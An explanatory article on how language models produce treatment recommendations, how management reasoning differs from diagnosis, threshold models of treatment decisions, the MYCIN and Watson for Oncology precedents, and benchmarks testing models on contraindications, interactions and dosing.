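# Treatment recommendation by language models: how it differs from diagnosis and what safety checks it needs

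## What is a treatment recommendation, and how does a language model produce one?

A treatment recommendation is a proposal of what to do for a particular patient. It may be a drug and its dose, a procedure, a referral to a specialist, a change of habits, or advice to wait and see how things go. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, large language models have been making treatment recommendations for patients asking questions at home and for doctors who want a second opinion. In a few places, these models now take part in prescribing.

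A language model is a program that learns from very large collections of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The leading models can discuss nearly any disease, but this does not mean their treatment recommendations suit a particular patient. Judging that requires knowing what a recommendation must contain.

### What goes into a recommendation

*Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* (Hartjes, Richir and colleagues, 2024), a review of how doctors learn to prescribe, follows an ordinary case. A man comes to the hospital with pain on urinating and pain in his left flank. The resident suspects a urinary infection and wants to start antibiotics. He must then decide whether the infection has reached the kidney, whether to give the drug by vein or by mouth, and whether it would interact with anything the patient already takes. He assumes the kidney is infected, to be safe, though the man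 has no fever. His supervisor prefers a different intravenous drug based on experience but cannot explain why. Some days later the patient is better, and the laboratory reports that cotrimoxazole and ciprofloxacin would both work. The supervisor leans toward cotrimoxazole, because good practice is to limit the use of ciprofloxacin, but says either will do. The resident talks it over with the patient and picks ciprofloxacin, which has fewer side effects and interactions for him.

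Clinicians use the term management reasoning for choosing a patient's treatment, tests and follow-up, as distinct from working out what is wrong. These choices depend partly on the patient's wishes, whereas a diagnosis does not. The number of possible actions is large. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for language models built from 100 real written consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists. It lists 4,249 possible actions across those cases, covering medical tests, medication, counseling, follow-up and procedures. One is a five-day course of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day.

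The resident checked the hospital's drug list for contraindications, which are facts about a patient that make a treatment dangerous. An absolute contraindication, such as a past life-threatening reaction to penicillin, rules the treatment out. A relative one has to be weighed. For example, poor kidney function may call for a lower dose or closer monitoring but not a different drug. The resident also consulted a clinical guideline, which is a professional or public body's published advice on how to treat a condition in a defined group of patients. Guidelines mostly take one condition at a time, but many patients have two or more long-term conditions at once, which is called multimorbidity. Treating one of these conditions can worsen another. Ibuprofen for a painful knee, for example, can put a patient with heart failure in the hospital. Hartjes and colleagues argue that if prescribing were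 only a matter of knowledge and guidelines, better guidelines should have reduced prescribing errors, and that this does not seem to have happened.

A model can make an error of commission by recommending something it should not, such as a high-risk drug for a patient who should not have it, or an error of omission by failing to recommend something it should, such as a critical test needed for a timely diagnosis. Omissions are easy to overlook because nothing in the text looks wrong. As a baseline, Wu and colleagues scored a dummy model that only ever advised reassurance, and it made 29 severely harmful errors across the 100 cases.

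### From record to plan

A language model bases its treatment recommendation on the text in its prompt, without examining the patient. That text may be two sentences from a worried relative or many pages of notes, laboratory values and medication lists. Missing information can affect the recommendation only if the model requests it or allows for its absence.

Much of the relevant information can go missing at this point. Patients leave out facts they do not know are relevant. Records have gaps and outdated entries. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announces the company's record-linking feature, warns users that a medication may stay on the list after they have stopped taking it. When a record is too long to include in full, software or a person selects extracts and can leave out an important line. Suppose the man with the kidney infection once had a severe reaction to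 a sulfa antibiotic, and the only record of it is a scanned letter from another hospital. If the letter is not in the prompt, cotrimoxazole, which contains a sulfa drug, looks like a good choice. Many test cases hide this problem because their writers have tidied them up. Wu and colleagues kept the original wording of their consultations, including the uncertainty and missing context.

Many medical tools add a retrieval step. The software turns the question into a search, finds passages in guidelines or drug references, and adds them to the prompt alongside the patient's details. This gives the model more current information than its training text, which ends at a fixed date. But a search for "kidney infection treatment" tends to return the standard regimen and may miss the paragraph on patients with failing kidneys three pages later. It can also return a passage without its exceptions, or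 one from an edition that has since been replaced. Chatbots without retrieval rely on what they learned in training and give the reader no passage to check.

The model then writes the plan one word or part of a word at a time, each depending on all the text before it. Many current models write working notes first, which gives them room to compare options. In either case, the model generates the dose the same way it generates the rest of the sentence. Unless the developers have added a separate check, no part of the system looks the dose up in a table or compares the drug with the allergy list. A fact in the prompt can therefore have no effect on the plan. The model may also confidently recommend one drug when an experienced doctor would consider two about equally good.

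Developers try to reduce some of this through training. OpenAI reports that its models now ask for missing context and explain their uncertainty more often. A model that asks a good question can get a fact that was missing at the start, if the user knows the answer.

Lastly, information can be lost when a clinician reads the plan. A clinician in a hurry may prescribe the drug but skip the line about repeating a blood test in a week. Clinicians may also accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Wu and colleagues point out that this bias is more likely to let errors through when a model is usually right.

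### Three settings of use

The public is by far the largest group of users. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Those totals cover every kind of health question, including those about lab results and exercise routines. Surveys give some idea of how many concern treatment. More than 40% of respondents to a December 2025 OpenAI survey reported using AI to learn about treatment options, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication. The West Health–Gallup Center polled more than 5,500 American adults between October and December 2025 and found that one in four had used AI for physical or mental health advice, which the drug-reference publisher epocrates puts at over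 66 million people. Many people ask on someone else's behalf. OpenAI estimates that Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week in October about somebody else's care, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026).

In this setting, no clinician reviews the answer before the patient sees it. OpenAI's executives say ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Fierce Healthcare noted that a Florida man was suing the company the week it released the record-linking feature. He claims that ChatGPT's "extremely dangerous medical recommendations" delayed his care for a blood clot in the lung.

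The second setting is a doctor asking for a second opinion. This is a form of clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice but leaves the decision to them. The best figures concern OpenEvidence, an American service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarizes a *JAMA* study of 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), from the Swiss site iamedicale, gives a further breakdown in which 33.1% of queries were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis. It also reports that between 35% and 88% of queries, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's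 own field. Doctors therefore often ask about subjects where they are least equipped to spot a bad answer. The *JAMA* study measured only use, not whether the answers were right, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

Bagla and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospital doctors and found that two-thirds had adopted AI without institutional oversight, though most used it in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters.

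In the third setting, the tool is built into the electronic medical record, as one has been in primary-care clinics in Kenya. It can take the patient's details from the record, so nobody has to retype them, and it can give advice without a request. Usage is harder to estimate in this setting. The closest figures come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted early in the year, which asked doctors which AI applications they had built into their practice. About 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% used it to summarize charts. Much of this is paperwork, and the survey did not count treatment advice separately.

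Those numbers also predate several product launches. The Miami Herald reported in June that Abridge, whose software transcribes patient visits, was adding decision support. On November 16, OpenAI announced agents that operate healthcare software directly (*More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). On December 4, OpenEvidence began offering its service inside any electronic health record, with no license or integration fee (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). Doctors who already use OpenEvidence in a browser tab may soon see it next to the prescribing screen, and the second and third settings will become harder to distinguish.

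### Two precedents: MYCIN and Watson for Oncology

Computer programs have recommended treatments since the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford wrote MYCIN. It chose antibiotics by applying if-then rules drawn from infectious-disease specialists' experience. MYCIN differed from a language model in ways that matter for safety, because it prompted the doctor for key information, calculated doses from the patient's weight and kidney function, and checked specific drugs against pregnancy, liver disease and age.

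*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a blind test of the program. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then wrote down their own choice for each case and rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. They did not know that a computer had produced any of the prescriptions.

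Evaluators rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was small, 52 favorable ratings out of 80 against 50, and the study covered only ten cases of one disease. The more lasting finding is that no prescriber, human or machine, satisfied the evaluators more than two-thirds of the time. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight evaluators chose penicillin, but the other four rejected that answer because they wanted a second drug added, so a test with a single correct answer would have marked half the experts wrong.

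Yu and colleagues also used a more objective measure, which was whether the drugs covered the microbe later found to be responsible. MYCIN's recommendations did in all ten cases, and so did the prescriptions of the doctors who had treated the patients. But judging treatment by this measure alone rewards overtreatment, and those doctors had often succeeded by prescribing broadly. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

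The test did not establish how the program affected patients. A few years earlier, Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had written that MYCIN ran only in a research setting and that its reliability still had to be established before routine use.

Hospitals adopted IBM's Watson for Oncology much more widely, on much weaker public evidence. It recommended cancer treatments for individual patients, and IBM said it covered 13 cancers and was used in 230 hospitals, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). In July 2018 the medical news outlet STAT published the contents of internal IBM slides, which described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that the company's own medical specialists and its customers had identified. According to the slides, the errors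 came from how Watson was trained. Engineers and an early partner, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data, and a few specialists' recommendations instead of guidelines, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. IBM had insisted that the advice was based on real patients.

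STAT reported no deaths from the advice, and "multiple examples" is not an error rate, so we can't tell from the slides how dangerous the product was. But they do show a weakness in a common measure of such systems, concordance, which is agreement between a recommendation and a reference such as a guideline or an expert panel's decision. A program that has learned the preferences of a few specialists will score well on concordance with them, even if their choices are poor ones for patients elsewhere. MYCIN's testers had sent its prescriptions to outsiders who did not know whose work they were grading. Healthcare Dive reported that the Watson slides date from June and July 2017, so IBM had the criticism about a year before the public saw it.

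## How does choosing a treatment differ from making a diagnosis?

In one of MYCIN's test cases, the specialists who graded its advice split evenly over whether penicillin alone was enough. Doctors disagree about diagnoses too, but a biopsy or a laboratory culture can often show who was right. Disagreements about treatment are harder to settle because the right choice can depend on which risks a patient will accept as well as on what is wrong with her.

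### What management reasoning involves

Most research on how doctors think has been about diagnosis. *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) defines management reasoning as choosing treatment, tests and follow-up and allocating limited resources, while taking account of people's preferences and the circumstances of the case. Circumstances also matter in diagnosis, for example when a patient with a cough used to work in a shipyard.

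To find out what this thinking consists of, three physicians and a cognitive psychologist watched ten videos of staged clinic visits and wrote 120 pages of notes. Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, in *Management Reasoning*, a companion paper from 2023, boil the notes down to twelve features:

- comparing several possible solutions and choosing among them
- ranking the preferences and constraints of the patient, the clinician and the health system
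- communicating and deciding together with the patient
- monitoring the plan and adjusting it
- handling the interplay of people, systems and competing priorities
- knowing the illness
- knowing the process, meaning how things get done in the local health system
- using management scripts, which are ready-made mental outlines of the options and steps for a type of problem
- acting as the patient's teacher, and as a salesperson who wins her agreement to the plan
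- building a relationship with the patient
- predicting what will happen, with the illness and with the plan
- organizing the visit, including the order of topics and the time for each

The list is a useful vocabulary, but the evidence for it is thin. The clips ran from 45 seconds to seven minutes and showed one good and one poor performance for each of five conditions. Three of the four investigators had proposed five of the features in an earlier essay, and they then found all five in the videos. Van Mook, Ryan and Abdoler, who held focus groups with 28 senior trainees at two American medical centers, still describe management reasoning as poorly understood.

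Doctors diagnose with the help of illness scripts, which are mental summaries of how a disease develops, from its risk factors to its symptoms. They use an illness script to find the one correct explanation for the patient's history, whereas the management script they use to plan treatment can lead to several correct plans. For a 44-year-old man with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, the management script might contain three possible drugs, advice on diet and exercise, a nurse visit in two weeks and a doctor's visit in two months. It also leaves blanks for the doctor to fill in, such as whether his ankles are swollen, whether his potassium is normal, and whether he would rather try losing weight for a while before he starts a pill.

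One of the least effective visits in the videos was also very fluent. The physician explained why treatment was necessary, recommended a single drug, listed its side effects, arranged follow-up and ended the visit without letting the patient speak. A chatbot's reply to a one-paragraph question can similarly be complete and well organized but leave out the patient's side of the conversation.

### One finding, four plans

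Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) give an example of how much missing information matters in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. A scan of a hospital patient happens to show a two-centimeter nodule, or small lump, in the upper part of a lung. A nodule of that size in that place has a high chance of being cancer, and the doctor has to decide what to do next.

If the patient is unlikely to come back, it might be best to do a biopsy before he leaves the hospital. If the health system can make sure he attends an outpatient appointment, the biopsy can wait until then. A patient reluctant to have an invasive procedure might instead have an outpatient PET scan, which shows how active the tissue is. For someone with limited time to live for other reasons, repeat scans over the following months may be enough.

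The nodule is identical in all four cases, but one plan depends on the patient's habits, one on the clinic's organization, one on the patient's wishes and one on his life expectancy. This is why people say that management has no single right answer. Several plans may be acceptable for a given patient, but others are still wrong, and the acceptable plans differ from one patient to the next. Repeat scans could be a serious mistake for a healthy 50-year-old, and an immediate biopsy could be a pointless ordeal for a dying man.

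The example also shows that diagnosis and management overlap. Three of the four plans aim to find out whether the nodule is cancer. Deciding how far to investigate is itself a management decision, since investigation has downsides.

A patient's circumstances can rule out a treatment that everyone agrees is medically best. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* (Devantier, Minda and colleagues, 2009) describes a woman with poorly controlled diabetes who should, on the biomedical evidence, inject insulin several times a day. But she lives alone with little family support, and her arthritis is so severe that she cannot handle the needle. A blind patient with diabetes has the same problem for a different reason. Participants in the study read a description of one patient and chose which of two others was the better match. Practicing endocrinologists were more likely than medical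 students to pair patients by the care they required, and less likely to pair them by surface features such as age and sex. Only 11 of the 159 endocrinologists contacted finished the task, so the result is suggestive at best. Still, it fits the idea that doctors learn to sort patients by what can be done for them as well as by disease.

Even where treatment has right answers, a correct diagnosis does not guarantee the right treatment. Tausendfreund, Braun and Schmidmaier (2022), in *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis*, chose osteoporosis, or brittle bones, because German guidelines are specific enough to mark a treatment as correct or incorrect. They gave ten written cases to 19 medical students and 23 physicians, all of whom had just watched a 20-minute video on how to diagnose and treat the condition. The students diagnosed 126 cases correctly but got every treatment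 decision right in only 52 of them. The physicians diagnosed 43 correctly and got every treatment decision right in 15. The test's design partly explains the gap, because each case required 18 answers about treatment and only six about diagnosis, which left more chances for error in treatment. But the most common cause of error was misreading the patient's situation, such as underestimating her risk of a fracture, which accounted for 57% of the errors in both groups, well ahead of gaps in knowledge.

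### The treatment threshold

In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that defines the exact relation between diagnosis and treatment. It applies when a patient may or may not have a disease and the doctor has one treatment to offer and no further tests to order. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains how it works.

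Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let B be the net benefit, meaning how much better off a patient with the disease will be with the treatment than without it, after subtracting side effects. Let H be the harm, meaning how much worse off a patient without the disease will be if she takes the treatment for nothing. Treating gains B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. It is therefore worth doing when

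p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, so the doctor should treat any patient whose chance of having the disease is higher than that. If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 50%. This matches what doctors do in extreme cases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

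Diagnosis supplies only p, the probability of disease. The harm H and benefit B depend on what the treatment does and how much the patient minds each result. Suppose two patients each have a 20% chance of the same infection. For the first, the antibiotic's benefit is nine times its harm, so her treatment threshold is 10% and she should take it. The second has a condition that makes side effects more likely, so the benefit is only twice the harm. Her threshold is 33%, so she should not take it. Even a perfect diagnostician would need to know H and B to decide which patient to treat.

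*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested whether doctors behave this way. The researchers sent 41 people, nearly all of them practicing physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a clot in the lung. The probability of a clot was always 50%, but fewer participants chose to treat when the benefit of treatment was smaller relative to its harm. Participants had been told the calculated threshold for the starting case, so the survey does not show that doctors make this calculation unprompted. The model that best fitted the answers combined calculation with gut feeling, including the regret a doctor expects to feel if the decision turns out to be wrong.

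*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of a test, which gives the doctor two thresholds. She should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. In between, she should test and base treatment on the result. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test as well as on the treatment.

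The formula makes strong assumptions. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the 1975 paper, that it applies only to a patient with at most one illness, for which a well-defined and effective treatment exists. They add that people understand probabilities poorly and find it difficult to put numbers on how good or bad an outcome would be. The one-illness assumption fails for older patients with multimorbidity.

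### A 78-year-old woman who fears bleeding

A 78-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. She also has reduced kidney function and painful arthritis, and she is afraid of bleeding. Her doctor must decide whether to recommend an anticoagulant, a drug that makes clots less likely and bleeding more likely. Her other conditions affect this choice because the kidneys clear many anticoagulants, so the drug can build up in her blood, and common arthritis painkillers such as ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding further.

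Nobody doubts the diagnosis, because a heart tracing shows it. So p equals 1, and the original formula reduces to the advice to treat if the net benefit is positive. All the difficulty is now inside B. Djulbegovic and colleagues' 2018 paper offers a version for this kind of case, where the doctor knows what condition the patient has and the uncertainty is about whether it will lead to a bad event. The rule is to treat when

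risk of the event without treatment > (w × added harm) / relative risk reduction

Here w is the weight the patient gives a major bleed relative to a stroke. It is 1 if she thinks they are equally bad, and 3 if she thinks the bleed is three times as bad.

The following numbers are illustrative. Without treatment, her risk of a stroke is 5% a year. The anticoagulant cuts that by two thirds, or 3.3 percentage points. It also raises her yearly risk of a major bleed by 1.5 points. Among 1,000 women like her, a year of treatment would prevent about 33 strokes and cause 15 major bleeds.

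If the patient considers a stroke and a bleed equally bad, she should take the drug, because it lowers her stroke risk by 3.3 percentage points and raises her bleeding risk by only 1.5. Her treatment threshold is 1.5 divided by two thirds, or 2.25%, and her 5% stroke risk is well above it. If she considers a bleed three times as bad as a stroke, the weighted harm rises to 4.5, which exceeds the 3.3-point benefit. Her threshold is then 6.75%, which is above her 5% risk, so she should not take the drug, even though her heart, kidneys and diagnosis are the same. The recommendation changes when she weights a bleed at about 2.2 times a stroke.

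Judging by the closest figures in the 2018 paper, our patient's weight of three for a bleed is unusual but within the range that real people hold. Those figures are for people who have had a clot in a vein, most of whom rated a bleed as about three quarters as bad as another clot. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, while others would accept none. Djulbegovic and colleagues applied these weights to a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, in which clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, while bleeding rose by 4.8 percentage points. Treatment was worthwhile when the risk of another clot without it exceeded 5.9% if patients weighed the two events equally, 4.4% at the typical weight, and 0.3% for those who most dreaded a clot. A stroke differs from a clot in the leg, however, and our patient might weigh it differently.

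The weight she gives to a bleed can also change, unlike her age. She may be imagining something worse or more frequent than the drug is likely to cause, or she may have watched her sister die of a bleed and know exactly what she fears. If a doctor explains the numbers and asks about the fear, the weight may fall from three to two, and then the answer is to treat. Cook and colleagues include this teaching on their list.

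The other numbers can change too. Suppose she has been taking ibuprofen for her arthritis, and stopping it would reduce the anticoagulant's added bleeding risk from 1.5 points to 1. Even at triple weight, the harm would then be 3.0, less than the benefit of 3.3, so the calculation would favor treatment. But she would need another way to control her pain. The doctor has to decide on the anticoagulant and the painkiller together, because each choice changes the balance of benefit and harm for the other.

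Using the wrong version of the formula can give a misleading threshold. If a doctor defines the "disease" as a future clot and also includes that clot in the benefit of treatment, she counts it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this mistake would produce a treatment threshold of 83% in the rivaroxaban example, so doctors would treat almost nobody.

### Waiting is a choice, and the plan keeps changing

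If the woman goes home without a prescription, she accepts a 5% yearly risk of stroke in exchange for a lower risk of bleeding. Goh and colleagues make the general point that watchful waiting is a deliberate choice with its own risks and benefits. A doctor can leave a diagnosis open while she gathers more information, but a patient waiting for a treatment decision is going untreated, which is itself one of the options.

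Doctors do not always feel the two kinds of mistake equally. The 2014 survey distinguishes the regret of failing to help from the regret of giving a treatment that did needless harm. A doctor who has recently seen a patient bleed to death on an anticoagulant may lean against the drug because of how much bleeding matters to her, rather than how much it matters to the patient. The resident in the kidney-infection case of Hartjes and colleagues leaned toward treating, to be safe, partly because he had missed a kidney infection a few weeks earlier.

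A treatment decision also has to be revisited. Our patient will probably still have atrial fibrillation at 80, but by then her kidneys may be weaker, she may have had a fall, and her risk of stroke will have risen with age. Each of these changes the balance of benefit and harm, so a recommendation is incomplete if it names a drug but leaves out what to monitor and when to reconsider. Doctors sometimes also revise the diagnosis based on how the patient responds to treatment. Hartjes and colleagues mention doctors who suspect heart failure and prescribe furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, partly to see whether the symptoms improve, which would strengthen the suspicion.

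### The outcome nobody sees

If the woman takes the anticoagulant and has no stroke in the following year, that outcome doesn't show whether treating her was the right decision. On the illustrative numbers, 950 out of 1,000 women like her would have no stroke without the drug, and about 983 would have none with it. The drug therefore prevents a stroke in about 33 of them, but neither they nor their doctors can tell which 33. Similarly, if she has a major bleed, it may be one of the 15 that the drug caused or one that would have happened anyway.

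Nobody ever observes what would have happened to a patient under the treatment option she did not take. Gouvernet and colleagues report a related complaint from practicing doctors that good decisions can turn out badly and bad ones can turn out well, so the outcome is a poor guide to the quality of the choice. Randomized trials get around the missing observation for groups by randomly assigning some patients to receive the drug and others not to, then comparing average outcomes. But the averages don't show which individuals benefited. Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that risk in any one patient is ultimately unknowable, and that doctors have no better way to tailor treatment than to rely on groups of similar people.

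A diagnosis is usually easier to check than a treatment choice, because it concerns something that is already true of the patient. If a doctor thinks a lung nodule is cancer, a biopsy can show whether she is right, and she can learn from the result. But not every diagnosis can be checked this way, since some conditions have no definitive test and many patients get better before anyone finds out what they had.

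### What a model has to learn from

When a model trains on text about diagnosis, the text often includes the correct answer, because a published case typically ends with the biopsy or culture result. Text about treatment usually describes what the doctor did and perhaps how the patient fared, but it cannot include how the same patient would have fared on a different treatment.

Treatment choice is particularly hard to learn from medical records. For example, a model might train on the records of 1,000 older women with atrial fibrillation, 400 of whom take no anticoagulant. Some declined it after a long conversation, some had a dangerous bleed years ago, and some had a doctor who forgot to prescribe it. If the notes leave out the reason, the model will learn that omitting the drug is common but won't be able to tell a careful choice from an oversight. The outcomes can also mislead. Doctors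 tend to give anticoagulants to the patients they think are most likely to have a stroke, so the women on the drug could have more strokes than the women off it even if the drug works.

Human trainees have a similar problem. Hartjes and colleagues warn that if a supervisor does not explain why they chose a drug, a resident may copy the choice without understanding it, and later give the drug to a patient who has the same disease but for whom the drug is unsuitable.

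Textbooks and guidelines are better than records in this respect, because many of their recommendations rest on trials that compared both options. A model trained on them may reproduce the finding that anticoagulants prevent about two thirds of strokes in patients like ours, but only the patient herself can say how much she dreads a bleed.

Even so, GPT-4 helped physicians with management decisions in a 2023–24 trial by Goh and colleagues. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected language models to be better suited to diagnosis because predicting the next word resembles the way doctors match symptoms to illness scripts. They suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback is part of the reason. In this stage of training, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model toward the answers the raters prefer, which can teach it to bring up the patient's circumstances.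 But the raters can't see how the plan not chosen would have turned out either, so they reward the plan that looks best to them.

Grading the finished model presents the same difficulty. An examiner can check a diagnosis against the biopsy, but she has to compare a treatment with what a doctor did or what a panel of experts would do. If her answer key lists an anticoagulant for a 78-year-old with atrial fibrillation, a model that takes into account what our patient says and advises against the drug will be marked wrong.

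## Can models spot contraindications, interactions and wrong doses?

The 78-year-old woman can judge for herself how bad a bleed would be, but her treatment plan can also contain errors that don't depend on her preferences, such as a tenfold overdose. Unsafe drugs and doses are therefore easier to grade than the rest of a plan, and researchers have tested models on them in several ways.

### Facts that make a drug unsafe

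Most contraindications come from one of six kinds of fact about the patient:

- allergy: someone who reacts to penicillin must also avoid amoxicillin, which is a penicillin under another name
- another disease: propranolol, a heart drug, can narrow the airways of a person with asthma
- another drug: several antibiotics strengthen the anticoagulant warfarin and can cause bleeding, which is an example of an interaction
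- organ function: metformin, a diabetes drug, builds up when the kidneys fail and can make the blood dangerously acidic
- pregnancy: ACE inhibitors, a common class of blood-pressure drug, can damage the baby's kidneys
- age: aspirin can trigger a rare but deadly illness in children, and sedatives make older people more likely to fall

As with contraindications and interactions, whether a dose is wrong often depends on the patient. A dose that suits most adults can be too much for a small child or for someone with weak kidneys. A wrong dose can also be a simple slip, such as taking methotrexate for arthritis every day instead of once a week, which can be fatal.

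Many of these rules have exceptions. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, searched English health records for patients whose prescriptions broke one of eight standard safety rules, and an experienced clinician reviewed 73 of them. The clinician agreed that something needed to change for all nine patients taking an anti-inflammatory drug despite a stomach ulcer, but for only six of the ten taking a beta-blocker (propranolol's class) despite asthma. Across all eight rules, the clinician disagreed with the rule in 30% of cases. A model that flags every broken rule would therefore raise many false alarms.

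### Why ibuprofen is dangerous for the 78-year-old

Ibuprofen, a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), relieves pain by reducing the body's production of prostaglandins, which promote inflammation but also protect the stomach lining and help keep blood flowing through the kidneys. Taking ibuprofen tablets therefore makes a bleeding ulcer more likely. The drug also makes platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, less sticky. Adding an anticoagulant weakens a later stage of clotting as well, so an ulcer that might have oozed for a while can bleed heavily.

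Her weak kidneys add to the risk because they rely more on prostaglandins, which ibuprofen suppresses. Ibuprofen can therefore reduce her kidney function further and let the anticoagulant build up, so it can both start a bleed and make it harder to stop.

A doctor would usually stop the tablets and try paracetamol, or an anti-inflammatory gel, which puts far less of the drug into the blood. Normand and colleagues found that the model they tested repeatedly treated drugs applied to the skin as if they carried the same risk as tablets. That mistake could rule out one of the better options for her.

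### Knowing the rule and missing the case

Models have had much of this knowledge for years. The review *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* describes an early comparison by Sheikh and colleagues, in which GPT-4's advice on non-prescription drugs and supplements for people with kidney disease agreed with a standard drug reference 81.4% of the time, up from 64.5% for its predecessor. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports that models are still weak on rare interactions and on guidelines published after their training. But a current model that would readily warn against combining ibuprofen with an anticoagulant can miss the combination in this woman's case.

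The simplest reason is that the ibuprofen may not be in her record, because she buys it at the supermarket. A model that receives only her prescriptions would have to prompt for a list of anything else she takes.

The fact may also be in the record but hard to notice. Her kidney function might be a single uncommented number among several years of blood tests. *RxEval* (2026) tests models on such long, detailed records. The model has to choose the right set of drugs from a list that includes wrong options tailored to the patient. Eight leading models that all scored above 89 on MedQA, a set of short medical exam questions, scored between 58.9 and 77.1 on RxEval. The scores are not directly comparable, because each MedQA question has one answer, while RxEval penalizes both missing and extra drugs. Still, the models' scores were much further apart on RxEval, so it reveals differences between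 them that MedQA no longer does.

Other rules apply only when several conditions are met together. The American label for the anticoagulant apixaban halves the usual dose for patients with atrial fibrillation who meet at least two of three conditions: they are 80 or older, they weigh 60 kg or less, or their blood creatinine, which rises as the kidneys weaken, is 1.5 mg/dL or more. Suppose our patient is 78, weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. She meets one condition and should take the full dose, but when she turns 80 she will meet two and should take half. A model that loosely associates old age and weak kidneys with low doses would recommend too low a dose now, leaving her less protected against a stroke.

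*RxSafeBench* (2025) gives models simulated consultations that involve a contraindication or an interaction and asks them to pick the most appropriate of three drugs. The best scores among the commercial models, which date from 2023 and 2024, were 45.8% on contraindication cases and 30.4%, by GPT-4, on interaction cases. The interaction score is below the 33% expected from random guessing, so some of those questions may be faulty, or the unsafe option may often be the usual drug for the disease.

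Checking a dose also requires arithmetic. *DrugRAG* (2025) found that models answering pharmacy questions made calculation errors, mixed up units and gave explanations that contradicted their final answers. Several models confused Tavist with Tavist ND, two allergy medicines with similar names but different active ingredients. OpenAI's o3 scored 89%, while Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%.

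### RxQA: how much does looking it up help?

An obvious remedy is to give the model a drug reference. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) at Google measured the benefit with RxQA, a test they wrote for AMIE, a research system that Google researchers have also compared with doctors in simulated consultations. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model AMIE is built on, drafted multiple-choice questions from the American and British national drug formularies, official collections of drug information. The researchers kept 600 questions that Gemini could answer correctly only when given the relevant drug's entry. Four pharmacists in each country then revised the questions and answers and rated their difficulty.

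AMIE and a group of primary care physicians took the test with and without references. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, report these scores:

| | Easier questions, no references | Easier questions, with references | Harder questions, no references | Harder questions, with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 52.8% | 73.8% | 50.6% | 57.9% |
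| Physicians | 46.6% | 67.4% | 41.5% | 47.8% |

Guessing would score 25%. AMIE's lead over the physicians is statistically significant only on the harder questions.

References raised both scores by about 21 points on the easier questions but by only six or seven on the harder ones. This is probably because the easier questions ask for something the entry states outright, such as a maximum dose, while the harder ones require the reader to apply the entry to a situation it does not describe. The physicians' small gain cannot be due to trouble finding the right page, because the researchers gave them the entry for each question. Some of the harder questions may also be flawed, since they include any that the pharmacists rated "impossible".

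The researchers kept only questions that Gemini needed help with, which lowered AMIE's score when it had no references and probably exaggerated how much consulting references helps in ordinary prescribing. They also compared AMIE with physicians but not with pharmacists, who often check doctors' prescriptions.

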